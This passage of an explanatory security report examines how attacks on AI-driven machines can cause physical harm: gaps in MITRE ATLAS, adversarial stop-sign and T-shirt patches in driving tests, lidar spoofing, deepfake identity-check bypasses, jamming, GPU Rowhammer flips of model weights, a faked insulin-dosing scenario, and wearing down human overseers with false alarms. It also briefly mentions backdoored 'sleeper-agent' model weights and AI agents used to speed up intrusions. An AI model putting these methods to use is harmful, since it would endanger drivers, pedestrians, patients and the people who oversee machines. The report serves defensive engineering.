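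The delays so far have varied. Microsoft disclosed SesameOp, malware that received its commands through OpenAI's API, on 3 November 2025, and MITRE listed the technique 51 days later, before the change to monthly releases. MITRE took 13 months to list hidden instructions in model templates, and did so after the change. A well-documented crime reported by a large company that contributes to ATLAS is probably easier to get listed than a piece of research.

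Criticism of ATLAS goes out of date too. A draft note from March 2026 said the catalogue lacked tactics for lateral movement (spreading from one system to others) and command and control (sending orders to a compromised system). Release 5.1.0, from four months earlier, already included both. In that release, MITRE dates command and control to April 2024 and lateral movement to October 2025.

According to MITRE (2021), ATLAS launched with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. ATT&CK's main matrix had exactly 14 tactics at the time, so ATLAS must have included lateral movement at launch, and MITRE must later have removed and restored it. A critic using a copy made in between would have been right that the tactic was missing from that copy. The five gaps that Kiribuchi and colleagues found may also be out of date, since any monthly release after July 2026 could have closed one.

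### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Even a catalogue with no delay would list an attack only after somebody had demonstrated it. Developers had been building on GPT-3 for about two years before Goodside posted his examples. Their products were presumably open to prompt injection all that time, but in 2021 MITRE had no demonstrated attack of this kind to list. An engineer could still have asked what would happen if the model ignored its instructions, without knowing how anyone might make it do so.

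AI models that do original security research could shorten this earlier period, when a weakness exists but nobody knows about it. Their effect on the queue is less clear, because they raise the discovery rate but could also reduce the delay by drafting entries from new papers. The false gaps in Foundjem and colleagues' results suggest that people would have to check those drafts. If AI tripled discoveries to nine a month and cut the delay from 12 months to four, 36 classes would still be waiting. The queue gets shorter only if listing speeds up by more than discovery does. For now it seems more likely to grow, because anyone can look for attacks but MITRE's curators have to approve every entry.

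A longer queue is not necessarily worse for safety. Some of the growth would come from researchers publishing more weaknesses, and engineers can read about an attack before MITRE lists it. This benefit depends on whoever finds an attack publishing it, which criminals have no reason to do. Microsoft published its sleeper-agent attack together with a means of detection, reporting that frontier AI agents can detect the altered weights.

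Attackers are also getting faster at using what they find. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed groups and criminals are adopting systems of cooperating AI agents to speed up break-ins. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance against "machine-speed" intrusions by attackers who use AI agents built for penetration testing. If attacks on AI systems speed up in the same way, they will be used sooner after they are demonstrated, and more of them will be listed only after the first victims, as poisoned tools were. An engineer who consults ATLAS should therefore also read at least the past year and a half of research on the kind of model the machine uses.

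## From a fooled model to physical harm

After finding an attack in ATLAS or in recent research, an engineer needs to work out whether it could injure anyone. That depends as much on the rest of the machine as on the model. Most experiments on this question concern self-driving cars, where an attack on the camera system could cause the car to miss a stop sign or a pedestrian.

### The harms that ATLAS names

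The External Harms technique in ATLAS has the same five sub-techniques in releases 5.1.0 and 2026.07, and the newest sub-techniques date from October 2023. The middle column below condenses MITRE's descriptions.

| Sub-technique | Harm described | Would a car crash fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay | Only if somebody staged it for money |
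| Reputational Harm | Loss of public trust in an organisation | Only the damage to the carmaker's name |
| Societal Harm | Harm to the public or to vulnerable groups, such as children seeing vulgar content | Possibly, for an injured pedestrian |
| User Harm | Various harms to individual victims, including financial and reputational ones | Possibly, for an injured passenger |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Theft of models or training data | No |

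No description mentions injury or physical damage. A crash recorded under User Harm or Societal Harm would carry the same label as an embarrassing deepfake.

Safety engineers begin instead with a list of harmful outcomes. For an automatic emergency braking system, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from three: damage to the vehicle, damage to surrounding property, and injury to a person.

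ATLAS lists many of the causes. Its sub-technique Physical Countermeasures includes adversarial patterns on stickers and T-shirts, decoys, and laser pointers. The description in MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* stops at the attacker's influence on the model, so an engineer can't learn from it whether a sticker on a stop sign would cause a crash.

### Where an error can stop or grow

Several links separate a wrong output from an injury, and the error can die out or get worse at each one.

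| Link | What can stop the error | What can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | It lasts for one frame, or the object is still far away | It recurs at the distance where the car has to decide |
| Tracking and fusion | The car remembers earlier detections, or another sensor disagrees | The car remembers a false object |
| Control decision | The car is already slowing for another reason | A small error cancels the command to brake |
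| Actuator | Limits on steering and acceleration | A delay uses up the braking distance |
| Surroundings | The junction is empty | The road is wet, or a lorry is close behind |
| Chance to recover | A driver or a separate braking system steps in | Nobody is watching, or there is too little time |
| Loss | The impact is slow | The car hits somebody on foot |

Tracking follows an object from one camera frame to the next, so that the car keeps a record of a sign when the detector briefly misses it. Fusion combines the readings of several sensors, and it only helps if whatever caused the camera's error did not also cause errors in the others.

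For the control link, Qi and colleagues use STPA's four kinds of unsafe command. A car can fail to brake, brake when it should not, brake at the wrong moment, or brake for too long or too briefly. Hiding a stop sign might prevent the braking or delay it. A fake sign might make the car brake hard in front of the lorry.

An attack's effect can depend on where it enters the system. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested small research cars whose motor controllers limit how far and how abruptly the cars can steer. When the team replaced the model's steering output, the cars still steered well off their normal course despite these limits. Delaying or dropping camera frames made the cars respond late but hardly changed their steering.

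Those cars drove at 1 to 2 metres per second, and the delays would matter more at road speed. The team set a tenth of a second as the longest delay that still allowed stable control. In that time a car covers 20 cm at 2 m/s and 1.4 m at 50 km/h. An attack that recomputed its alterations for every frame also slowed the cars down, but it was running on the cars' own computers, so a printed pattern would not have that side effect.

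*AD²* (2026) points out that each output of a driving system affects its later inputs, so errors can cascade. A car that drifts left gets a different view of the road, and the model may perform worse on that view.

### A stop sign at 60 metres

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Its camera can detect a stop sign from 60 m away, and it brakes at 4 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is:

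v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 24 m

That leaves 36 m, which the car covers in about 2.6 seconds. At 10 frames per second, it has 25 frames to detect the sign. Suppose also that the car confirms a sign after three consecutive detections and then stores it, and that an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability h, independently of the other frames.

The car misses the sign if the 25 frames contain no run of three detections. Let f(n) be the chance that n frames contain no such run. Then f(0), f(1) and f(2) are 1, f(3) is 1 − (1 − h)³, and for longer sequences:

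f(n) = f(n − 1) − h(1 − h)³ × f(n − 4)

The subtracted term is the chance that the first run of three detections ends exactly at frame n. This requires a hidden frame followed by three detections, with no earlier run of three.

| Chance that the attack hides the sign in a frame | Chance that the car misses the sign |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 98% |

An attack that works in half the frames makes the car miss about one sign in seven. If the attack works in 90% of frames, the car misses nearly every sign because it rarely gets the three detections in a row that it requires.

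The car's brakes and the road surface can change these figures even when the attack stays the same. With the sign hidden in half the frames, a half-second delay in the brakes leaves the car 20 frames to decide and raises the chance of a miss from 14% to 21%. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 48 m to stop, which leaves eight frames to decide and raises the chance of a miss to 58%.

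A late decision is still better than none. If the car confirms the sign from 10 m away and brakes at 8 m/s², it crosses the stop line at about 21 km/h, with roughly a sixth of its original kinetic energy. Nobody gets hurt if the junction is empty.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that frames are independent. Consecutive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle, so an attack that hides it in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the sign is either hidden for the whole approach or visible throughout. The car then misses it 50% of the time when h is 0.5 and 90% when h is 0.9. Correlation between frames therefore makes the weaker attack much more dangerous and the stronger one slightly less dangerous.

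The timing of the hidden frames can matter more than their number. An attack that hid the sign for the first half of the approach but not the second would work in about 50% of frames, but the car would never miss the sign. Hiding the sign in exactly every third frame, which a projector might do but a sticker can't, would make the car miss it every time, with only eight frames out of 25 hidden.

### Simulated cars that stopped anyway

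For years, researchers seldom checked how a fooled model affected the rest of the car. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars and found that only 25.4% of the work included tests of system-level effects. The figure was 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most studied area, and 100% for the drone attack research used for comparison.

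They then reproduced three attacks that hide stop signs and tested them in a simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for a total of 45 combinations. Two of the attacks never made the car run the sign. The third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, but it succeeded only at 10 mph. At higher speeds, the car had already started tracking the sign from further away, and it covered the last few metres too quickly for the tracker to drop the sign.

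A year later, an overlapping team ran a fuller test in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They studied five pairings of an attack with an object detector, a network that finds objects in images. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them beside a road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then applied those rates to a simulated car with a tracker and with planning and speed-control software from two driving systems, Baidu Apollo and OpenPilot.

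The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, but the car never ran the sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks mostly failed at the distance where the car had to start braking. Braking from 30 mph takes about 15 m, and one attack left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m away.

The team then redesigned the attacks to suit the car. They focused on the distances at which the car has to decide and weighted the sign's apparent sizes to match a real approach. The table shows the results for three of the pairings. RP2 and FTE are published attacks, and the YOLO models are detectors.

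| Attack and detector | Frames hidden, original | Frames hidden, redesigned | Signs run, original | Signs run, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

With the redesign, the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, and the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. (The 10% result needed one further adjustment.) In the worked example, too, beyond a certain point, a modest improvement in the attack makes the car fail nearly every time.

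The original results of zero also depended on the car's settings. At 35 mph with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Autoware's tracker confirms and forgets objects one frame sooner. With braking of 6 m/s², the attack failed with both trackers' settings.

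The zeros are also doubtful because the simulation dropped detections at random within each band of distances, which assumes, like the worked example, that misses are independent. If missed detections cluster on a real road, the tracker would lose the sign more often than it did in the simulator. On the other hand, the attackers knew the detectors' inner workings, which real attackers often would not.

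The stop-sign results understate the danger that printed patterns pose to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. With YOLOv5 as the detector, the original shirt caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 60% of runs at 35 mph.

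### Cars that remember signs

Attacks on real cars have succeeded in some tests and failed in others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently deceived a commercial car in real driving conditions. Attacks were less successful in a broader test, presented at a security conference in February 2025. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four commercial car models. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed the altered signs using publicly available detectors.

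Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. The two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three trials.

Published success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from RP2, whose original paper reported a success rate of only 18.9% against unfamiliar models. FTE, which had the highest reported rate at 89.8%, failed against every car.

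Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the failure. Three of the four models still had a sign in memory 60 seconds after seeing it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past its position. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker trying to fake one has to succeed only once. In one of the paper's illustrations, an attack that works in 50% of frames never hides a sign and always fakes one.

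Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while two attacks fooled a car that had it.

The tests may also have made hiding look harder than it is on a road. The team drove on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, a speed at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m. A car that stores the signs it detects has many chances to detect one in that time. In the earlier simulations by Shen and colleagues, low speed helped the attacker because the tracker had time to discard earlier detections. An engineer needs to know how long a system keeps a detection to decide whether slow or fast approaches are the worse case.

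A successful attack in these tests meant only that the car failed to display the sign to its driver, who could still look through the windscreen and stop.

### Planners without a separate tracker

Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end planner, a single network that turns sensor data into a path for the car. These systems have no separate tracker to absorb errors, so the results for stop signs and trackers may not apply to them.

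*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test four planners of this kind against a patch designed for printing. On one drive, the attack counted as successful against all four. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25% for another. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may represent only two extra collisions. The result across the full set of drives is more persuasive, with one planner's rate of unsafe time to collision (too few seconds left before an impact) rising from 4.9% to 22.8%.

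The same experiment shows why the attack's own success rate needs checking. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner, but the planner's collision rate did not change.

Tests in which the car's actions affect what it sees next are harder to interpret. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason about a scene before choosing a path. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road even without an attack. When a car is already driving badly, an attack can replace one kind of accident with another, so counting only one kind may hide the damage.

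Collision totals can mislead for a similar reason. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated cars that exchange messages and traced how false messages affected speed commands and movements. In one run, a car accelerated from 0.57 m/s and was moving at 6.57 m/s when it hit the stationary car that had sent the message. When several attacks ran together, seven collisions were associated with attacked messages, but the total number of collisions was the same as with no attack, so comparing totals would have missed them.

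These 2026 results come from simulations and recorded drives, and some are based on a few collisions. They show that attacks can change how a complete driving system behaves, but not how often such attacks would injure people on real roads.

### Ranking attacks by their effect

Tracing an attack through to the physical harm it could cause can lower its priority for an engineer as well as raise it. If a car keeps detected signs in memory and brakes hard for them, hiding a stop sign becomes a less urgent threat and faking one becomes more urgent. The priority of the same attack can even differ between parts of one building.

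A warehouse forklift moving at 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops within 1 m. Suppose a pattern on a person's vest hides the wearer in half the frames, and the forklift uses the car's rule of three consecutive detections at 10 frames per second. In an open aisle with a 10 m camera view, there are 45 frames in which to detect the person, and the forklift fails to stop in time about 3% of the time. If the person steps out from behind a rack 2 m away, there are only five frames, and it fails 75% of the time. Both figures assume independent frames, but the difference is large enough to justify checking blind corners first.

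To make such a ranking, an engineer needs measurements that attack papers often leave out. The most useful are how often the attack works at the distance where the machine has to decide, and how many frames in a row it hides the object. The engineer also needs a run without an attack for comparison. In the stop-sign tests, YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign from more than 20 m away, about the distance a car needs to brake from 35 mph.

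A low ranking applies only to the configuration tested. In simulation, one attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the braking and tracker settings. Engineers should therefore repeat the analysis when a software update changes the tracker or when the brakes wear.

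## Attacks on sensors, networks and computing platforms

Printed patterns and altered signs exploit what a model has learned. An attacker can also make a machine dangerous while its model works correctly, by feeding the model false data or delaying its output. Or the attacker can tamper with the computer that runs the model.

One way to tell these attacks from adversarial inputs is to ask whether a perfect model would have made the same mistake. If stickers make a detector miss a stop sign, the camera's picture is still accurate and a person looking at it would see the sign, so the weakness is in the function the model learned. If an attacker replaces the picture with a recording of an empty road, a person would miss the sign too, and training the model to resist stickers would not help.

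These attacks act at three layers:

- Sensors: the model receives data that do not match its surroundings.
- Network: the output is right for the moment when the sensor took its reading, but it reaches the brakes late or never.
- Platform: the attacker has altered the machine, which no longer computes the function that the developers trained.

Some attacks belong to both classes. For example, someone could calculate which pattern would best confuse the detector, then shine that pattern into the camera.

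### How attackers deceive sensors

A satellite positioning receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so shifting one signal by 100 nanoseconds changes the apparent distance to that satellite by 30 m.

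A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An attacker can fire extra pulses that the lidar registers as echoes, either to create a false object or to swamp the echoes from a real one. Because the light travels out and back, a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a surface by 15 m.

A laser or a strong lamp can blind a camera. Less obviously, sound can disrupt motion sensors. The gyroscopes in phones and drones contain tiny vibrating parts, and sound at the right pitch can shake those parts so that the sensor registers a rotation that is not happening.

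Researchers at Keio University and the University of California, Irvine, tested a lidar attack on a moving car and presented the results in February 2025. Their equipment could track the car and aim at its lidar from 110 m away. With the car driving at 60 km/h, they hid an object from the lidar with a success rate of at least 96%, until the car was within its braking distance of about 20 m. The attack required knowing the timing of the lidar's scan. Even so, it complicates MITRE's advice to check cameras against independent sensors such as lidar, because an attacker who can deceive both may leave the car without an accurate reading from either.

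### Replacing the camera

The attackers in the $77 million tax fraud used a virtual camera app to feed a prepared video to the facial recognition service, so they did not need to interfere with a camera.

The identity verification company iProov has since shown that the method works with widely available tools. Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that iProov's red team, working in a test environment, used face-swap software and a virtual camera to complete a mobile identity check under a false identity. The team got past the liveness check, which asks users to move or gesture to prove that they are present. According to SecurityBrief US, replacing the camera's feed also removes some protections that depend on trusting the phone's hardware.

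These cases are borderline, because a better deepfake detector might have rejected the videos. But a good enough video contains no sign that it bypassed the camera. To rule out a bypass, the service would need proof from the phone that its camera recorded the video.

The usual descriptions of the tax fraud obscure this. A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) calls it an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under "Adversarial Example". Researchers mostly use that term for inputs that exploit the function a model has learned. An engineer who relied on the label might improve the face-matching model and leave the camera feed unprotected.

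### Late and missing messages

A correct output can become unsafe if it arrives too late. The warehouse forklift moves at 2 m/s and stops within 1 m, so if a person steps out 2 m ahead, it has half a second to start braking. Its three detections take 0.3 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for the warning to get from the model to the brakes.

Suppose somebody floods the warehouse's wireless network, and the warning takes half a second to arrive. Although the model detects the person in every frame, the forklift begins to brake 0.8 seconds after the person appears, with 0.4 m left, and hits the person at about 1.5 m/s.

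Messages can also disappear. If the model repeats its warning with every frame, three warnings can arrive in time. Interference with an independent 50% chance of destroying each message would stop all three 12.5% of the time, but a jammer that blocks the channel for a full second would always stop them all.

When an attacker jams the messages sent to the forklift, what it does without them matters more than the model's accuracy. If it brakes only when it receives a warning, it will keep driving towards hazards it would otherwise have been warned about. It is safer to let the forklift move only while it keeps receiving messages that the way is clear, because jamming then stops it, which costs the warehouse money but injures nobody. An attacker could record and replay the "clear" messages, so each one also needs a time stamp and a signature that outsiders cannot forge.

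When Nguyen, Lee and Husain delayed or dropped camera frames, their small research cars responded late but steered almost normally. The forklift causes the injury by steering normally but braking late.

### Changing a model through its memory

Rowhammer works because computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly activating one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If those rows hold a model's weights, the flipped bits change the weights.

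*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The attacker and the victim took turns using an Nvidia A6000, as customers of a cloud service might. The attacker first looked for weak cells in memory that their own program controlled. That program then released the part containing a weak cell, the victim's program stored its model there, and the attacker hammered the rows nearby.

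The weakest cells changed after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row, within the about 22 milliseconds before the memory refreshes its charges. The chip's defence refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it seems to track only 16 rows in each bank of memory. The attack worked once the team used at least 17 rows.

The damage depended on which bit changed. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa, which holds the digits. The value is roughly:

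± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa / 1024)

Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Changes to the mantissa have a much smaller effect. The table gives average results for five image classifiers, using the most damaging of 50 attempts on each.

| Bit changed | Effect on the weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
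|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | Multiplied by 65,536 | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Seventh-lowest mantissa bit | Grows by at most 6% | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | Grows by at most 0.1% | 71.26% | 71.24% |

The classifiers chose among 1,000 categories, so an accuracy of 0.08% is no better than guessing. Taking the worst of 50 attempts exaggerates the attack's power only slightly, because eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. All 50 attempts took about half an hour.

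The team found only eight changeable bits in the four banks they attacked, and none on two other Nvidia processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080. None of the eight could be used to seriously damage models that use 32 bits per weight. The attack also worked only if the owner had left error correction off, as it is by default on this kind of processor. Turning it on would repair single changed bits, but it would take up 6.5% of the memory and slow AI workloads by 3–10%.

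Three later attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, start by changing bits on the GPU and can end with control of the whole computer (The Hacker News, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that a team tested 25 GPUs with the same type of memory as the A6000 and found most of them vulnerable, while newer memory types resisted. A setting that restricts the GPU's access to the computer's main memory blocks two of the attacks, but it is off by default. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that the third works even with the setting on. An intruder who controls the computer can alter the camera's pictures before they reach the model, or the commands after they leave it, without damaging the model's weights.

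Outside users seldom share a forklift's computer, so the risk is greater if the warehouse sends its images to a rented GPU for analysis. A ruined classifier gives absurd answers, but damage to a person detector could be hard to notice because the detector might report nobody, which is also the normal output for an empty aisle. Showing the detector a known picture of a person every few minutes would be an inexpensive test.

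### A false glucose reading

Medical devices show most clearly how an attack can reach a patient through the equipment around a model. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan et al., 2025) covers 15 devices with machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. Five help manage diabetes. The others include a heart rhythm analyser, a nerve monitor used during surgery, and several tools for diagnosing cancer or eye disease.

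The team looked up each device's likely model type, the known attacks on such models, and known weaknesses in the equipment that supplies the data. They judged 11 of the 15 devices open to false data injection, in which an attacker slips false readings into the model's input. The entry points were often ordinary. One tool for detecting diabetic eye disease takes its pictures from a camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7, an operating system with known security holes. An attack on this tool could lead to loss of vision. The team lists a potentially fatal effect for nine of the 15 devices.

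The researchers made these assessments on paper, without attacking any patient's equipment. They had to guess the type of model in several devices because manufacturers often do not disclose it.

One detailed case study analyzes d-Nav, a device that recommends insulin doses, using a version of STPA that adds attackers to the analysis. A glucose meter sends readings over the patient's home Wi-Fi to a server, where a model predicts the patient's future glucose level. Software then calculates a dose, which the patient injects or a pump delivers. The analysis starts from the hazard, dangerously low blood sugar, and the unsafe action that causes it, giving too much insulin. It then identifies what could lead to that action.

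In the resulting scenario, the attacker breaks into the patient's Wi-Fi network through a known, unpatched flaw in the router, then intercepts the meter's readings and replaces them with false ones. The model mispredicts the patient's glucose level, the software calculates too large a dose, and the patient receives it. The attacker never breaks into d-Nav itself, so the manufacturer could not have stopped the attack by securing only its own software.

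A language model wrote the nine steps of this scenario without considering safety margins that might interrupt them. A limit on the dose, or a patient who distrusts a strange reading, could prevent the harm. In one step, the attacker uses a model inversion attack to calculate the most damaging false value, which makes the scenario similar to an adversarial input attack. A crude version probably does not need that step, because a reading that is far too high would lead almost any dosing method to recommend more insulin, whether or not the method had learned from data.

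FDA records provide better evidence for the second step, in which bad data puts a patient at risk. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports from 2015 to 2024 about devices that use machine learning. About 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. In one 2019 report, a Bluetooth fault led a heart monitor to miss an irregular rhythm. The reports do not suggest that attackers caused these events, but an attacker who interrupted the same connection could cause the same failure.

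### What the catalogues cover

ATLAS names tools that disrupt sensors, such as laser pointers, in its Physical Countermeasures sub-technique. But MITRE places that sub-technique under Acquire Infrastructure, alongside renting servers and buying web domains, so it covers how an attacker obtains these tools.

The technique Physical Environment Access is broader. In release 5.1.0, MITRE describes an attacker "modifying the data in the collection process", which could include a false lidar echo. The description doesn't mention lidar, satellite positioning or motion sensors.

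Other lists cover more of the machinery. MITRE's ATT&CK has a separate matrix for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. It includes false reports from equipment, blocked commands and damage to property. The October 2026 release has 78 techniques, 26 sub-techniques and 18 types of equipment in that matrix, and adds attacks on American water utilities. MITRE also publishes EMB3D, a list of threats to embedded devices, the small computers built into machines. Engineers look up the threats that apply to their device's features, such as its memory or ports.

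| Attack | Closest ATLAS entry | Other MITRE list | Left for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lidar echo | Physical Environment Access | Industrial matrix, on false reports | How the model reacts to a believable false reading |
| Late or blocked warning | Denial of AI Service, on overloading the model | Industrial matrix, on blocked commands | How late a warning can be before somebody is hurt |
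| Changed bit in a weight | Poison AI Model, on altered weights | EMB3D, on faults in hardware | Whether anyone would notice the damaged model |

The causes of most of these hazards therefore appear in some list, but the path from a jammed channel through a correct model to an injury does not, so this is mainly a tracing gap. The absence of Rowhammer, one of the five attacks that Kiribuchi and colleagues could not find in ATLAS, is instead a recording gap, because altering a model's weights is clearly within the catalogue's scope. One new sub-technique would close it.

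A catalogue of attacks on AI can reasonably avoid repeating everything that can go wrong with a radio or a laser, because duplicate entries would become inconsistent and specialists in industrial security will keep theirs more accurate. MITRE could link to the specialists' lists instead. Many ATLAS entries already have a field for the matching ATT&CK technique, but MITRE gives none for Physical Countermeasures or for Hardware, the entry on tampering with the supply of chips.

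### Who could connect the lists

MITRE is the obvious candidate to link these catalogues, since it publishes all of them. It has also built a tool, which Cunningham and Dotter call the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, for searching the relationships between ATLAS entries. If MITRE added the industrial matrix and EMB3D to this tool, an engineer could look up threats to a model and then threats to the network and hardware around it. For now, Cunningham and Dotter's account of recent work emphasizes AI agents and language models.

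Even a combined list could not show how the parts of a particular machine are connected, and often no single company knows. Twiist, an automated insulin system that the FDA approved in 2025, uses a pump from one company, dosing software from a second and a glucose sensor from a third. The dosing software does not use machine learning, but Mitra and colleagues expect systems of this kind to adopt it. Each supplier can assess its own part and still miss an attack on the connection between two parts.

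A regulator can require an assessment of the whole system, but the results so far are poor. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries of FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning and found that over 65% either did not explain how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or described an inadequate method. No summary from before 2014 mentioned such an assessment, though the summaries have improved in recent years.

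The forklift's manufacturer knows the model and the brakes, while the warehouse runs the wireless network. The buyer could require the manufacturer to state in the contract the longest delay at which the forklift still stops in time. The warehouse's network staff could then measure the actual delay on a busy day, and again with a jammer switched on.

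## Attacks on the people who operate and review AI systems

Many AI systems depend on a person who can stop the machine or refuse what it proposes, and an attacker can target that person. The attack may affect the person's judgement, their attention or the time they have for each decision, and it may leave the AI system untouched.

An attacker can deliberately trigger false alarms in a forklift's automatic stop, hoping that the supervisor will lose patience and switch it off. A supervisor who switches it off after a morning of false alarms from a badly adjusted camera has made an honest mistake, and no attack has taken place.

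An engineer can recognise this class by asking whether a person with unlimited time and attention would have made the same decision. The weakness is in the human part of the system if that person would have refused, and in the sensor if false sensor data would have deceived them too. Some crimes exploit both people and software, such as thefts in which the attacker deceives staff and hijacks an AI tool.

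Three groups of people are exposed in different ways:

| Role | Task in the warehouse | What an attacker could do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watches the forklifts and can stop them | Cause repeated false alarms | The operator ignores a real alarm |
| Reviewer | Approves route changes that an AI agent proposes | Bury a dangerous change among harmless ones | Forklifts drive through an aisle where people are working |
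| Labeller or fault reporter | Marks people in training pictures, or reports near misses | Supply wrong suggestions or false reports | The next model misses people, or a real fault goes unrepaired |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "in the loop" for a person who approves each decision and "on the loop" for one who monitors and steps in when needed. An operator on the loop may have seconds to act, while a reviewer in the loop can in principle take longer because the action waits for approval. A labeller's mistake may not hurt anyone until months later, when the company deploys a model trained on it.

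### Why people trust or ignore a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator who sees no alarm and so doesn't look at the camera picture makes an error of omission.

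People also become less vigilant when they watch for something that rarely happens. A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless requests in a row has had little practice at refusing any, and an attacker can wait until then to submit a harmful one.

Alarm fatigue makes people respond more slowly, stop responding or turn the alarm off after many false alarms. This can be a sensible reaction. If a forklift gives ten alarms a day and one is real, checking them all is worthwhile. If an attacker adds 90 false alarms a day, only 1% are real, and an operator with other work to do may reasonably stop checking every one.

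Explanations and citations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they are meant to help people judge it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a route-planning agent might explain that an aisle is empty because the night shift has ended. This helps a reviewer who can check a camera in the aisle, but may only make the request more believable to one who can't.

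### Experiments on people checking AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Software for labelling training data can therefore help someone who supplies wrong suggestions if labellers can accept a label with one click but have to draw a new outline to correct it.

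Training or motivation may help people resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received advice that might contradict it, and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Both rates might be higher in ordinary use, because asking people to decide before they see a recommendation is a way to reduce over-reliance. The experiment also measured only errors of commission.

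Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, paid online participants did tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. A warehouse reviewer is closer to these experts than to the online participants, at least at the start of a shift.

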